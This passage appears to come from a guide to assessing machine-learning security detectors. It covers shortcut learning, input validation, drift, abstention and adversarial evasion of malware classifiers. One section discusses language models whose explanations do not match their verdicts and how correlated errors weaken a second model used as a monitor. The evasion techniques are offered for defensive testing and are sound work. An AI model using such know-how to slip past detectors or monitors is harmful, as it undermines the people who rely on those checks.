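An expert then reads the tree and decides whether its questions make sense. A tree that sorts nearly all the traffic using only two or three features is suspicious, although the problem may just be easy and not need machine learning.

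#### A worked case: the VPN detector

A virtual private network (VPN) carries traffic through an encrypted tunnel. One published neural network classifies whether a session used a VPN from its first 784 bytes, with precision and recall of 99.9 per cent or better. Jacobs and colleagues reproduced the network and ran Trustee on it. The resulting decision tree had three questions and matched all of the network's classifications on the test data.

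The tree first split the samples by whether byte 49 was 17 or less. The researchers went back to the raw files to find out what this byte meant. The ordinary traffic included Ethernet headers, which contain the hardware addresses of machines on the local network. About 90 per cent of the VPN samples had no such header, so everything from byte 40 onwards was in a different place.

The tree's question about byte 49 had nothing to do with encryption or tunnels. In those VPN samples, the byte was a code for the protocol, either 6 or 17. In the ordinary samples, it was part of the hardware address of a computer the dataset's makers had used. A byte can have any value from 0 to 255, so most addresses have a number above 17 there. Two of the computers happened to have a lower one, and the tree used another byte to classify them.

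Jacobs and colleagues then checked the tree by changing the three bytes it used in the VPN samples to look like ordinary traffic. If the tree had described the network completely, the network would have got every VPN sample wrong. Instead, its F1 score stayed at 0.955, because it had also learned other shortcuts nearby. The score fell only when the researchers altered larger blocks. It dropped to 0.734 when they altered the first 64 bytes and to 0.398 when they altered the first 128, with recall in the second case not much better than random guessing. The tree had correctly revealed the kind of fault, but fixing only those three bytes would not have helped.

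#### What else Trustee exposed

A random forest trained on CIC-IDS-2017 appeared to detect Heartbleed perfectly. The test set contained as few as three examples, so the true detection rate could have been as low as 37 per cent even for similar attacks. Trustee's decision tree identified all the Heartbleed traffic by the size of the server's largest reply. After that feature was removed, timing distinguished the attacks from other traffic almost as well, because the people who staged them had never closed the connections between requests.

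The researchers generated 1,000 new attacks with the same tool and closed each connection after the server leaked its data. The forest caught none of them. The tree was again incomplete, because its main rule should have caught the new attacks, which had similar reply sizes.

Another model, nPrintML, treats every bit of a packet's headers as a separate feature, 4,480 in all, and had an F1 of 0.999 on the same collection. Its tree relied on *time to live*, a counter that each router reduces by one. The counter starts at 64 on the attackers' Linux machine and 128 on their Windows machine. The attacks came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside, so the counter indicated where a packet had started rather than what it was doing.

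Time to live can be a sensible feature for other tasks. When the same method was used to identify a machine's operating system, Trustee's tree also used this counter, which made sense because operating systems start it at different values. The assessor therefore has to judge each feature against the detector's task.

Three years later, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues, in *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, reported on nine models from eight reproducible papers, all with F1 scores close to 1. They called a model credible if a user could trust it and expect it to work in new settings. They judged that none of the nine met this standard, and traced every failure to the training data. The article is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because it is an editorial without peer review, the team includes Trustee's developers, they chose the papers informally, and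 seven of the nine models had appeared in the earlier study. However, the two new cases, both large models pre-trained on network traffic, suggest that newer designs also have the problem.

### Checks that change the data

An assessor can test for a suspected shortcut without Trustee, for example by removing the suspect feature, but the result depends on whether the supplier then retrains the model. Arp and colleagues tried both with software that identifies programmers from their code. Their data came from a programming contest in which many entrants had each pasted the same unused template into all their own entries. Deleting the unused code from the test files alone cut accuracy by 48 per cent, which showed how much the software depended on it. Deleting it from the training files as well and retraining left accuracy only 6 or 7 per cent below the original, so the remaining code also contained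 real signs of style.

A high score after retraining can also be a sign of bad data. Jacobs and colleagues kept removing the features nPrintML relied on most until only one field of optional settings remained, and the retrained model still had an F1 of 0.990. That one field is unlikely to contain the real signs of a dozen different attacks, so the dataset was probably full of shortcuts. In such cases, the remedy is better data. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes a cycle in which researchers inspect a tree, deal with the shortcut and train again. After they removed a time-to-live shortcut, the new models relied on the size of a connection's initial window. They dealt with that shortcut too and then saw no other obvious ones.

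The assessor can also change an input in a way that shouldn't affect the verdict. For the malware model, the assessor could add the trusted company's name to a description field in 300 malicious files that the model flags, then run them again. If many files now pass, the model depends on the name. If no verdict changes, the rule of three suggests that the addition would get fewer than 1 per cent of similar files past the model. The assessor should also change related fields together, because the VPN network was barely affected when three bytes changed but failed when 128 did.

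For connection records, harmless changes include changing the name of the office computer or the hardware address of its network card. Changing the time of day may not be harmless, because a connection at three in the morning may be more suspicious than one at noon. The supplier and the agency should therefore agree in advance which changes the detector ought to ignore.

Testing on another network is the most demanding of these checks. Jacobs and colleagues recorded traffic at a university and ran nPrintML on about 4,000 flows. It detected none of the 1,344 denial-of-service attempts and only 14 per cent of the port scans, in which an attacker checks which services a machine offers. Most scans in its training data consisted of a single packet, and the model had learned to identify scans by the absence of a second packet, but most scanners at the university sent one.

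The university labels came from Suricata, the signature tool, and the researchers counted flows without an alert as harmless. Some of those flows may have been attacks that Suricata missed, so the exact figures are uncertain, but label errors are unlikely to explain a detection rate of zero. To avoid introducing new shortcuts in its own trial, the agency should stage attacks from several machines with different operating systems, both inside and outside the network, and vary details such as when connections close.

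### When an explanation misleads

Trustee describes a model as a whole, while tools such as LIME and SHAP explain one decision at a time. LIME makes small changes to an input and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP divides the score among the features by how much each contributes. Either could show an analyst that the laptop's alert came mainly from its regular connections. But an assessor who looks at 50 such explanations may miss a shortcut that affects other alerts. In the netUnicorn work, LIME and SHAP gave results consistent with the time-to-live shortcut, but the researchers thought this was not enough to show that the models had learned it.

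Explanations can also vary from one run to the next. Jacobs and colleagues ran Trustee 50 times on the Heartbleed model without the final step that compares trees. Most of the trees made similar decisions, but a few agreed with the others only about 80 per cent of the time. Trustee selects the most typical tree to reduce the chance of an odd result, but ten trees can agree with one another and all leave out the same part of the model's reasoning.

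Fidelity has the same weakness as accuracy when attacks are rare. A tree could agree with the gateway model on 99.9 per cent of a day's events and still give a different output from the model on every attack. An assessor should ask for fidelity on malicious and flagged events separately, and repeat the measurement after altering the features the tree uses.

Trustee has other limits that its developers acknowledge. A decision tree can't imitate every complex model, and they have tested the tool mainly on models that learn from labelled examples. Finding a shortcut proves that a model is faulty, but a model may still be faulty if none is found. People also have to interpret the results. When Arp and colleagues asked which symbols mattered most to VulDeePecker, brackets and commas ranked high, which is hard to make sense of.

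Analysts can help find faulty logic if they judge events before seeing the detector's verdict. Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that a person who reads the machine's verdict first is no longer an independent check. The agency could give two analysts the raw records for 100 events, ask each for a verdict and a reason, and only then show them the detector's explanation. If they disagree with that explanation, they should investigate before blaming the model. Willinger and colleagues note that a decision tree may reveal a legitimate rule that the experts did not know.

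### Language models that explain themselves

Some agencies may use language models to sort alerts or examine suspicious code. These models can explain their verdicts in plain English. For the laptop, such a model might write: "Closed as harmless. The domain belongs to an accounting supplier and the connections match its update schedule." But the model generates this explanation as text, just as it generates the verdict, and nothing guarantees that the explanation describes what led to the verdict. A fluent explanation could persuade an analyst to close an alert they would have left open if they had seen only a score.

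Older research found serious problems of this kind in code analysis. Ullah and colleagues, as summarised by Ghanem, tested eight language models on finding vulnerabilities. The models gave different answers on different runs, and their stated reasoning often did not match their conclusions. Trivial renaming changed GPT-4's answer in about one case in six, and adding unrelated library functions changed it in about one in four. Ding and colleagues found that another code model's F1 fell from 68 per cent to about 3 per cent after they removed duplicates and wrong labels from the benchmark. Tests of network detectors have the same flaw.

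Suppliers have since replaced the models that produced those percentages, and performance at finding flaws has improved. According to Ghanem, automated systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities (86 per cent) in the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software. These systems combined language models with conventional analysis tools, and running a program can confirm a flaw even if the model's explanation of it is wrong. The result is therefore good evidence that such systems can find vulnerabilities, but it is little help in judging whether a language model's account of a closed alert is true.

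The agency can test this on the version of the model it intends to use. For the laptop alert, it could replace the accounting supplier's domain with a meaningless one and change nothing else. If the model still closes the alert and its explanation now refers to the update schedule, the domain was not necessary to the decision, although it may have contributed. If the explanation still describes the domain as the supplier's, it is false. The tester should also rename the laptop and reorder the log entries, and should run each variant 20 times because a single changed answer might be random variation.

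Ghanem shows why having a second language model check the first may help less than expected. Let *b*(*x*) be the chance that the first model wrongly closes alert *x*, and *t*(*x*) the chance that the second misses the mistake. If the two err independently on any given alert, the share of alerts with an undetected mistake is the average of *b*(*x*)*t*(*x*), which equals the average of *b* times the average of *t*, plus their covariance. The covariance is positive when both models tend to err on the same alerts.

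Suppose half of all real attacks are easy to recognise and half are hard. The first model wrongly closes 1 per cent of the easy ones and 9 per cent of the hard ones, an average of 5 per cent. The second misses 2 per cent of those mistakes on easy attacks and 18 per cent on hard ones, an average of 10 per cent. Multiplying the averages gives an estimate of 5 attacks in 1,000 getting past both models, but the true figure is about 8. The gap grows if the models learned from the same data or come from the same base model. Ghanem also cites Goel and colleagues' finding that language models' errors are growing more alike as the models become more capable.

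The agency can measure the overlap by comparing how often the second model misses the first one's real mistakes with how often it misses mistakes that testers planted. It can also check some claims without a language model. A short program can look up the registration date of the laptop's domain, check whether the domain is on the accounting supplier's published list, and keep the alert open if the stated reason is wrong.

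## Checking live inputs before the detector acts on them

The record of the laptop's connection can become false, incomplete or garbled at the sensor, the relay that forwards it or the parser, so the agency can check the data at each stage. When a check fails, the agency should usually keep the record and alert an engineer, because the record might be the only trace of an attack.

### Whether the sensor is genuine and still working

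An intruder who plugs a small computer into the office network can send the log collector thousands of fake records of harmless traffic under the gateway sensor's name. If every real sensor signs its records with a secret key, the collector can check the signatures and reject the forgeries. But an intruder who takes over the sensor can sign false records with its key, and they will pass the check.

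A dead sensor is harder to notice, because it sends nothing that could fail a check. The detector receives no events and raises no alerts, which looks the same as a quiet day. Sensors can send a short "heartbeat" message every minute, so that the collector can warn an engineer when several in a row are missing.

Some sensors are always offline for ordinary reasons, such as a laptop being switched off. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the security company's report on its July 2024 outage, puts the usual week-to-week variation in its connected sensors at about 1 per cent. In an agency with 5,000 office computers, that would be about 50 machines, so one disabled sensor would not stand out in the total. The agency would have to follow up each machine whose sensor is silent while other records, such as logins, show the machine in use.

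A heartbeat also can't show that a sensor receives all the traffic. If engineers route one department's connections around the gateway, the sensor will keep reporting normally. Comparing its totals with the routers' traffic counts would reveal the gap.

### Whether records are complete, in order and unaltered

Missing records can change a score as well as hide an event. If an overloaded relay drops a third of the records, some of the laptop's ten-minute gaps will look like gaps of 20 or 30 minutes. Suppose this lowers the regularity feature *r* from 0.9 to 0.5. The score falls to 0.62 and the alert disappears, just as if the malware had waited random intervals. The sensor can number its records so that the collector can detect the loss when record 4,121 follows record 4,117. Numbering won't reveal events that the sensor never recorded.

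The collector can protect stored records by adding to each one a hash of the record before it. If an intruder deletes the record of the laptop's three o'clock connection, the hash in the next record will no longer match the record before it. The intruder could recalculate every later hash to hide the change, so the collector should regularly copy the latest hash to a separate machine that the intruder can't reach.

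The hashes protect a record only after it is written. If malware on the laptop hides its process from the operating system, the log will omit that process, and the hash chain will not reveal the omission.

### The 2026 federal logging memo

US civilian agencies have new rules for the logs that many of their detectors depend on. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), replaced rules from 2021. Vought judged some of the old requirements, such as keeping vast quantities of logs with no clear use, unworkable for most agencies. The memo excludes national security systems and certain defence and intelligence systems.

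Its deadlines run from the publication of CISA's technical guidance, the Logging Reference Architecture. Barmettler (2026), in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, dates this to 20 August 2026, which gives the following timetable:

| Level | Deadline | Minimum share of a system's assets in a central inventory | Minimum share of those assets with the required logs | Protection of logs |
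|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 December 2026 | 70% | 50% | Storage only |
| 2 | 16 February 2027 | 80% | 80% | Encryption in storage |
| 3 | 6 July 2027 | 90% | 90% | Encryption in storage and transit, regular hashing |
| 4 | None | 95% | 95% | Encryption, tighter access controls and regular reviews |

The two percentages multiply. At Level 1, an agency needs logs from half of the 70 per cent of assets in its inventory, or 35 per cent of the total. It could meet the December deadline while its detectors received no logs from about two-thirds of its assets. Even at Level 3, the required coverage is only 81 per cent.

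The gateway claim covers January to March 2027, before the Level 3 deadline, so the memo would not require the agency to hash its logs during that period. An assessor who wants protection against tampering should therefore make it a condition of the certificate.

Other parts of the memo would help sooner. It requires consistently accurate timestamps, which the regularity feature needs, and logs that identify the addresses, ports and protocols in a connection. Its baseline also requires agencies to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, although the lower maturity levels require less. A year may not be long enough for an anomaly detector. If an agency deletes logs after 12 months and an intruder arrived 14 months ago, the agency will have no clean record of normal activity to compare with today's.

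In Federal News Network's *‘Detect, understand, respond’ driving OMB, CISA’s latest cyber efforts*, Mike Duffy, the acting federal chief information security officer, measures success by how well agencies detect and respond to attackers, not by how much data they collect. The maturity levels mostly measure coverage, storage and whether logs produce alerts, and they set no minimum share of attacks to detect. The CISA guidance comes closer to Duffy's measure, with a self-assessment of whether logs are usable and timely, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*.

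### Whether the fields and values make sense

A *schema* lists the fields that a record must contain and the type of value in each. The collector can use it to reject a record with a missing address or a port number above 65,535. The collector can also compare fields with one another to catch errors that leave each value valid on its own. For example, if a sensor update swaps the source and destination of each connection, both are still valid addresses, but an outbound connection now appears to start outside the agency.

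A value can pass the schema and still be wrong. Feature *a*, which is 1 for a recently registered domain, depends on a lookup service. If that service fails and the software fills in 0 for every domain, each record will still pass, but the laptop's score will fall from 0.85 to 0.43. The software should record a failed lookup as "unknown", and the agency should watch the daily share of connections for which *a* is 1. A sudden drop to zero would reveal the fault, though the agency might miss a failure that affected only a few domains.

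### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

The schema can also be wrong. CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of attack. Between sensor releases, the company sends it configuration files containing new patterns to look for. In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a type of pattern for attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

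For five months the mismatch did no harm. The tests and the first patterns sent to customers accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read it. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more patterns, one of which required a particular value in that field. A program called the Content Validator checked both patterns as if the sensor would supply 21 inputs, and passed them. The sensor then tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. Because part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

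Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. That was less than 1 per cent of the total, but the update disrupted hospitals and airlines.

The file contained behavioural rules, which CrowdStrike describes as separate from the AI models on its sensor, so this was not a failure of a learned model. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) reports that the company's analysis and an outside review found no way for an attacker to exploit the bug. These are the company's own reports, but they describe the fault in enough detail for other engineers to assess the explanation.

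An assessor could have tested the accuracy of Falcon's models thoroughly without finding this fault. Certification of the sensor did not prevent it either. CrowdStrike puts each new Windows release of the sensor through a Microsoft certification programme, which tests it with the configuration files current at the time, but the faulty file came later. A certificate for the gateway detector should therefore specify whether it covers later configuration updates and, if so, which tests each update must pass.

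Those tests should run the update on the actual sensor. The Content Validator compared the patterns with a definition that did not match the code, so it approved an update that the sensor could not handle. The sensor also did not check the length of the list. If it had, it could have rejected the bad pattern and kept running.

CrowdStrike has since added such a check and begun releasing updates in stages, and it lets customers choose when to receive them. The agency could use this control to try each update on a few dozen machines first. The other machines would lack the new patterns during a day-long trial, so the agency might shorten it if an attack were under way.

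### Whether the detector and the target read a file the same way

An attacker can deliberately create the kind of mismatch that occurred by accident between CrowdStrike's validator and sensor. Suppose the attacker sends the laptop a ZIP archive containing two files with the same name, the first harmless and the second malicious. If the gateway's parser keeps only the first and the laptop's software opens the second, the detector will correctly label the harmless file but never check the malicious one.

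The agency can reduce this risk by unpacking archives at the gateway with the same software its office computers use. It can also run two parsers and hold any file they disagree on. Some harmless files also have small defects, so a strict rule might delay ordinary email.

A file can be unsafe even when both parsers agree on it. They may both read a malicious program correctly, and neither can open an encrypted archive whose password was sent to the recipient in a separate message.

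### Whether the input resembles the training data

A file that every parser reads correctly may still be unlike anything in the training data. For example, the first programs written for a new type of office device might share few features with older software, harmless or malicious. Most classifiers will give such a file a score anyway, because they have no output for "neither". The agency can instead let the detector *abstain*, meaning it gives no verdict and passes the file on for another kind of analysis.

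*Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to decide when a detector should abstain. The method, *conformal evaluation*, compares a new sample with past samples of the class the model predicted. If nearly all the past samples fit that class better than the new one does, the detector withholds its verdict.

Suppose the gateway's file scanner is a random forest of 100 decision trees, and 70 of them vote that a new program is benign. One possible measure of poor fit, or *nonconformity*, is the share of trees that disagree with the verdict. For this program, it is 0.30. The agency calculates the same measure for ten known benign files that it kept out of training, and gets 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.10, 0.12, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.41. The program's *p-value* is then

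*p* = (past benign files with a nonconformity of at least 0.30) / (all past benign files) = 1/10 = 0.1.

If the agency has set a minimum *p*-value of 0.15 for benign verdicts, the detector abstains. A second program has a nonconformity of 0.06. Six of the ten past files fitted at least as badly, so its *p*-value is 0.6 and the benign verdict stands. Malicious verdicts have their own past files and minimum. In practice the agency would need far more than ten files, since with ten the *p*-value can change only in steps of 0.1.

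The *p*-value shows only how a file compares with past benign files on the chosen measure, not the probability that the file is benign. A poor measure makes it unreliable. For example, if 98 trees happened to agree on a completely unfamiliar program, its *p*-value would be 0.9 and the detector would accept the verdict.

#### What Transcendent achieved

The original Transcend was too slow for large collections because it retrained the classifier once for every training sample. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, estimated that this would take 1.9 years of processor time on their data. Their revised method, Transcendent, took 11.5 hours when it used a single held-out portion of the training data. A more thorough version, which holds out each of ten portions in turn and takes a majority vote, took about 36 hours of processor time.

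Barbero and colleagues also thought that the original Android test had been too easy. It had joined two separate datasets to imitate drift, and by one standard measure the malware in training and testing differed more than three times as much as in data that had changed naturally. They instead used about 259,000 Android apps from a single source. They trained the DREBIN detector on apps from 2014 and tested it month by month until the end of 2018. Its average F1 scores over those four years were:

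| Basis for abstaining | All apps, without abstention | Apps it gave a verdict on | Apps it withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*-values, one held-out portion | 0.440 | 0.762 | 0.000 |
| *p*-values, ten portions voting | 0.483 | 0.950 | 0.064 |
| The model's own probabilities, ten portions | 0.455 | 0.532 | 0.410 |

Without abstention, DREBIN became worse than random in under a year. When *p*-values determined which verdicts to withhold, it was much more reliable on the remaining apps. Using the model's own probabilities instead helped little, because it often meant withholding correct verdicts and keeping wrong ones.

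The F1 of zero in the last column shows that DREBIN would have missed all the withheld malware. Barbero and colleagues interpret it as showing that DREBIN would have misclassified every withheld app, but F1 doesn't count harmless apps correctly labelled harmless. Transcendent may therefore have withheld some of those unnecessarily.

They also tested Transcendent on Windows programs from 2017. When a wave of unfamiliar malware arrived in the sixth month, Transcendent withheld more verdicts and made no additional errors. On PDF files, which had changed much less, abstaining based on the model's own probabilities worked far better than on Android apps, but still not as well as Transcendent.

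#### The cost of abstaining

During calibration, Barbero and colleagues allowed Transcendent to withhold up to 15 per cent of verdicts. In the Android test it withheld an average of about 26 verdicts a day, and the share withheld rose each year. They cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day, so people could have examined all the withheld samples.

At the gateway, abstaining on 15 per cent of events would mean 1.5 million abstentions a day. The agency's analysts cleared 200 alerts a day in their trial, and a detector that only just met the claim would produce about 190, leaving room for perhaps ten abstentions. Other software would have to handle the rest, for example by running withheld files on an isolated machine and recording what they do. The agency could also set stricter limits on abstention. Barbero and colleagues kept the share below 10 per cent with different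 settings, but accuracy on the remaining apps fell.

Abstention can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose a supplier tests 1,000 malicious files, and the detector flags 700, passes 50 as benign and gives no verdict on 250. It has caught 93 per cent of the files it gave a verdict on, but only 70 per cent of the total. If nobody examines the other 250 before they reach the laptop, the 70 per cent figure is the relevant one. A certificate should state the detection rate over all files, the share that received no verdict and what happens to those files.

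### Detecting a change in the whole stream

A steady increase in unfamiliar files suggests that the model is becoming outdated, though a single one may mean nothing. Barbero and colleagues recommend treating a rising share of withheld verdicts as a signal to retrain. The agency could then respond before anyone had measured a fall in accuracy.

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that tests based on a model's performance are generally more reliable than tests based on changes in its data. But performance tests need correct labels soon after each event, and malware labels usually arrive late, as *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) points out. If it takes six weeks to confirm which files were malicious, an accuracy test will detect a fall in accuracy at least six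 weeks late.

Tests on the data alone are faster but raise alarms for harmless changes, such as a new video service. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) measures whether each feature still indicates the same class, which is more closely related to errors. If ordinary cloud services began using a new domain every day, feature *a* would stop being a sign of malware, and the model's weight for it would become misleading. The agency would still need some recent labelled events to detect this.

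*WATCH* (2025) also tries to adapt to mild changes and raise an alarm only for harmful ones. It uses a weighted version of a test that works like a series of bets. In a simple version of the test, the agency starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 whenever a new event has a *p*-value below 0.5, and by 0.5 otherwise. If nothing has changed, *p*-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the stake won't grow on average, and the chance that it will ever reach 100 is at most 1 per cent. Twelve low values in a row would raise it to about 130 and set off an alarm.

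The 1 per cent limit depends on the order of events being arbitrary, which is rarely true of network traffic. One unusual program could open twelve similar connections in a second and trigger the alarm by itself. The agency would do better to sample events from different machines, or run the test on daily summaries.

Researchers have not settled which drift method works best. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) found that a neural network's simple confidence score matched or beat more complex methods in some settings, whereas probabilities did poorly in the Transcendent experiment. *CITADEL* (2025) reports lower scores for Transcendent than for several newer methods, but it compared how well they chose samples for analysts to label, and a method that does this poorly may still abstain well. The agency should therefore test abstention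 on its own events, in date order.

Automatic retraining also needs care. Barbero and colleagues tested DroidEvolver, a detector that updates itself using its own predicted labels. This kept its performance stable for a while, but in the last four months of the two-year test, wrong labels made the model worse, which led it to produce more wrong labels. Drift alarms should lead to new labels from analysts or another independent source.

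### Authentic, well-formed and still deceptive

An intruder may not need to forge or damage any data. According to a summary of event-logging guidance by Haq, the Chinese state-backed hacking group Volt Typhoon relies almost exclusively on "living off the land", which means using legitimate tools already on a victim's machines. If such an intruder uses a stolen password and a standard administration program, the logs will accurately record a valid account running an approved tool.

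Checks for unfamiliar inputs have a related weakness, since an attacker can try to make malware resemble ordinary software. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested attacks that had to fool a malware classifier and keep the file off a list of the most unfamiliar samples, which analysts would inspect. Large changes to the malware could backfire against a drift detector called CADE, which measures distance from the centre of each class, because they made the file look unfamiliar. They could work better against Transcendent, which in this test measured distance from the boundary between classes, so a file far over on the benign side looked typical however odd it was.

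The gateway has the same problem with the attacker who waits a month before using his domain and relays his traffic through a popular file-sharing service. A genuine sensor reports his connection in a complete record with plausible values, and the connection resembles thousands of harmless ones in the training data. The model gives it a score of about 0.06, and the input checks give the agency no reason to doubt that score.

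## Testing the detector against inputs made to deceive it

Input checks can't stop an attacker whose traffic looks ordinary, so the agency has to pay testers to imitate one. Under the gateway claim, the testers have ten working days to try to deceive the detector, after which it must still flag at least 70 per cent of malware connections.

Many methods for testing detectors against deceptive inputs come from research on photographs. A researcher slightly changes the pixels in a picture of a cat, and the model labels it a dog. The altered picture only has to look the same to a person, but altered malware still has to run, and altered traffic still has to reach the attacker's controller in a form it can parse.

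Network traffic is harder to alter than pictures, as Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) explain in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*. Features depend on one another, so an attacker who sends more packets also changes the number of bytes. Many fields have fixed meanings, and a random value in one can break the connection or alert a tool that checks protocols.

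### Changing features and changing real objects

In the three-feature gateway model, the laptop's connection has a sum of 1.7, and the model raises an alert at about 1.39. An attacker who knows the weights can calculate that lowering the regularity feature *r* from 0.9 to 0.79 would avoid the alert. Raising *k*, which shows whether other machines use the domain, from 0 to 0.2 would also avoid it, but no real connection can have that value because *k* is always 0 or 1. The attacker can lower *r* by adding random delays, but longer gaps would also mean fewer connections per hour, which a larger model might count.

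Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, put this distinction into mathematical terms. Let *φ* be the function that turns a real object *o*, such as a file, into its features. An attack on the features needs a change *δ* such that the model labels *φ*(*o*) + *δ* benign. An attack on the real object needs a transformation *T* such that the model labels *φ*(*T*(*o*)) benign and *T*(*o*) still works. For software, the attacker usually can't run *φ* backwards to get from the features he wants to a file that has them, so he has to change the file, recompute its features and accept any side effects.

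Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone who designs such an attack to specify four things:

- the changes the attacker can make, such as adding code but not removing it
- what the object must still do, and which tests establish that it does
- whether the result would look plausible to a person who inspected it
- whether the changes would survive ordinary processing, such as a tool that strips out unused code.

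The researchers then attacked DREBIN, the Android detector from the earlier experiments, using a collection of about 170,000 apps. The attack added code from harmless apps to malware and ensured that the added code never ran. The attacker knew everything about the model. Every app that the researchers' tool could process without errors got past both DREBIN and a hardened version of it, which forces an attacker to change more features. Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds.

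The hardened version forced attackers to change more features, but adding many was little harder than adding a few, because each piece of borrowed code added several. A supplier who reports that an attacker "must change 50 features" has therefore not shown that evasion is difficult.

The researchers installed and started each altered app on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone, which would reveal a badly damaged app. They did not watch each app carry out its malicious task, and relied on the attack's design to preserve that behaviour. The 100 per cent success rate also excludes apps on which the tool failed, so a real attacker would lose some apps.

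### A test procedure

Before testing the gateway detector, the agency and the testers should agree in writing on what the attacker knows and what feedback he gets. The usual measure of feedback is a *query budget*, the number of times he can submit an input and see the result. The attacker can't see the agency's alerts, so his query budget at the gateway is zero. But he can buy the same product and query his own copy as often as he likes, so a test that allowed him only 100 queries in total would be too easy to pass.

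Feedback can also be indirect. Ennaji and colleagues describe attackers who learn about a detector from its response time or use of computing resources. If the agency disconnects a machine soon after each alert, the attacker can also learn the verdict from the disconnection.

The test should include an attacker who knows the defence. In *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction*, Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025) tested their own defence for a Windows malware classifier. One attack that used only the model's outputs succeeded 24.3 per cent of the time and needed 2,847 queries on average. An attack adapted to the defence succeeded 31.5 per cent of the time and needed 38 queries on average, so a limit on queries would have done little to stop it.

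The testers then need to check that each altered sample still works. They can run the original malware on an isolated network with their own controller, plant a marked file and confirm that the malware sends it back, then repeat the test with the altered version. Running the original first matters because some malware won't run in a test environment, and the testers might otherwise blame the alteration. Checking the samples can change the result considerably, as it did for the malware that Severi and colleagues altered.

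Suppose the testers use 100 unrelated malware tools, of which the detector catches 95 before any disguise. A useful report would give the results for each kind of attacker separately (these figures are invented):

| Attacker's knowledge and feedback | Tools newly hidden and still working | Tools the detector still catches |
|---|---|---|
| Simple disguises, no access to the product | 6 | 89 |
| Own copy of the product, 100 queries per tool | 11 | 84 |
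| Own copy, 10,000 queries per tool | 17 | 78 |
| Full knowledge of the model, threshold and defence | 28 | 67 |

In the last row, the testers might have got 40 tools classified as benign and then found that 12 of them no longer reached their controller. Counting those 12 as successful evasions, or leaving the attacker's failures out of the total, would make the detector look worse than it is.

The gateway claim assumes an attacker with his own copy, so the result in the third row decides whether the detector passes. It passes narrowly. If the true detection rate under attack were 70 per cent, the detector would catch 78 or more of 100 tools just under 5 per cent of the time, and 77 or more about 8 per cent of the time. The test in the last row is still worth running because it shows how much of the detector's performance depends on keeping the threshold and the defence secret.

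### Why a fixed set of attacks misleads

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives strong evidence against relying on the same set of automated attacks to compare every detector, even though this would be cheaper than designing attacks for each one. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 published defences, mostly for image classifiers, from three leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the developers had tested their defences with *adaptive* attacks, which are designed for the defence being tested. Tramèr and colleagues still got past all 13 using techniques that were already well known.

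One defence made the model's scores jump erratically when an image changed slightly. Many attacks use the *gradient*, which shows how the score responds to a tiny change in each input, and the jumps made the gradient useless. The developers ran attacks of 20 to 40 steps and reported that the model, which also had adversarial training, still classified 50 per cent of attacked images correctly. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over thousands of nearby images at each step, accuracy fell to 0.16 per cent.

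Another defence added random noise to each image and rejected the image if the model's scores changed in an unusual way. Its developers claimed that it detected 71.4 per cent of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks made the model either too confident or too close to changing its classification. They instead designed attacks to produce scores like those of an ordinary image, and the defence detected none of them.

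A third defence relied so heavily on random numbers that it misclassified the same unaltered image 5 to 10 per cent of the time. An attacker could resubmit an image until the model made a mistake. If a malware scanner randomly missed a file 5 per cent of the time, an attacker who sent the file 20 times would have a 64 per cent chance of getting it through at least once, though the failed attempts might raise alerts.

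Developers often test their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting it. Tramèr and colleagues, who broke 13 defences, conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated and that testers have to study each defence. They chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not mean that every defence fails. The evidence also comes from images and audio, where an attacker has fewer constraints than someone altering malware. Still, a supplier's list of failed attacks is weak evidence unless somebody tried to defeat that particular product.

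### What DARPA's GARD programme delivered

DARPA announced its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme in 2019. The programme's main public products are testing tools. Armory, a testbed from the company Two Six Technologies, lets researchers run attacks and defences under the same conditions and repeat each other's results. The programme also supported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences that IBM had started earlier. MITRE produced APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patterns designed to fool object-recognition systems. Google researchers contributed teaching material.

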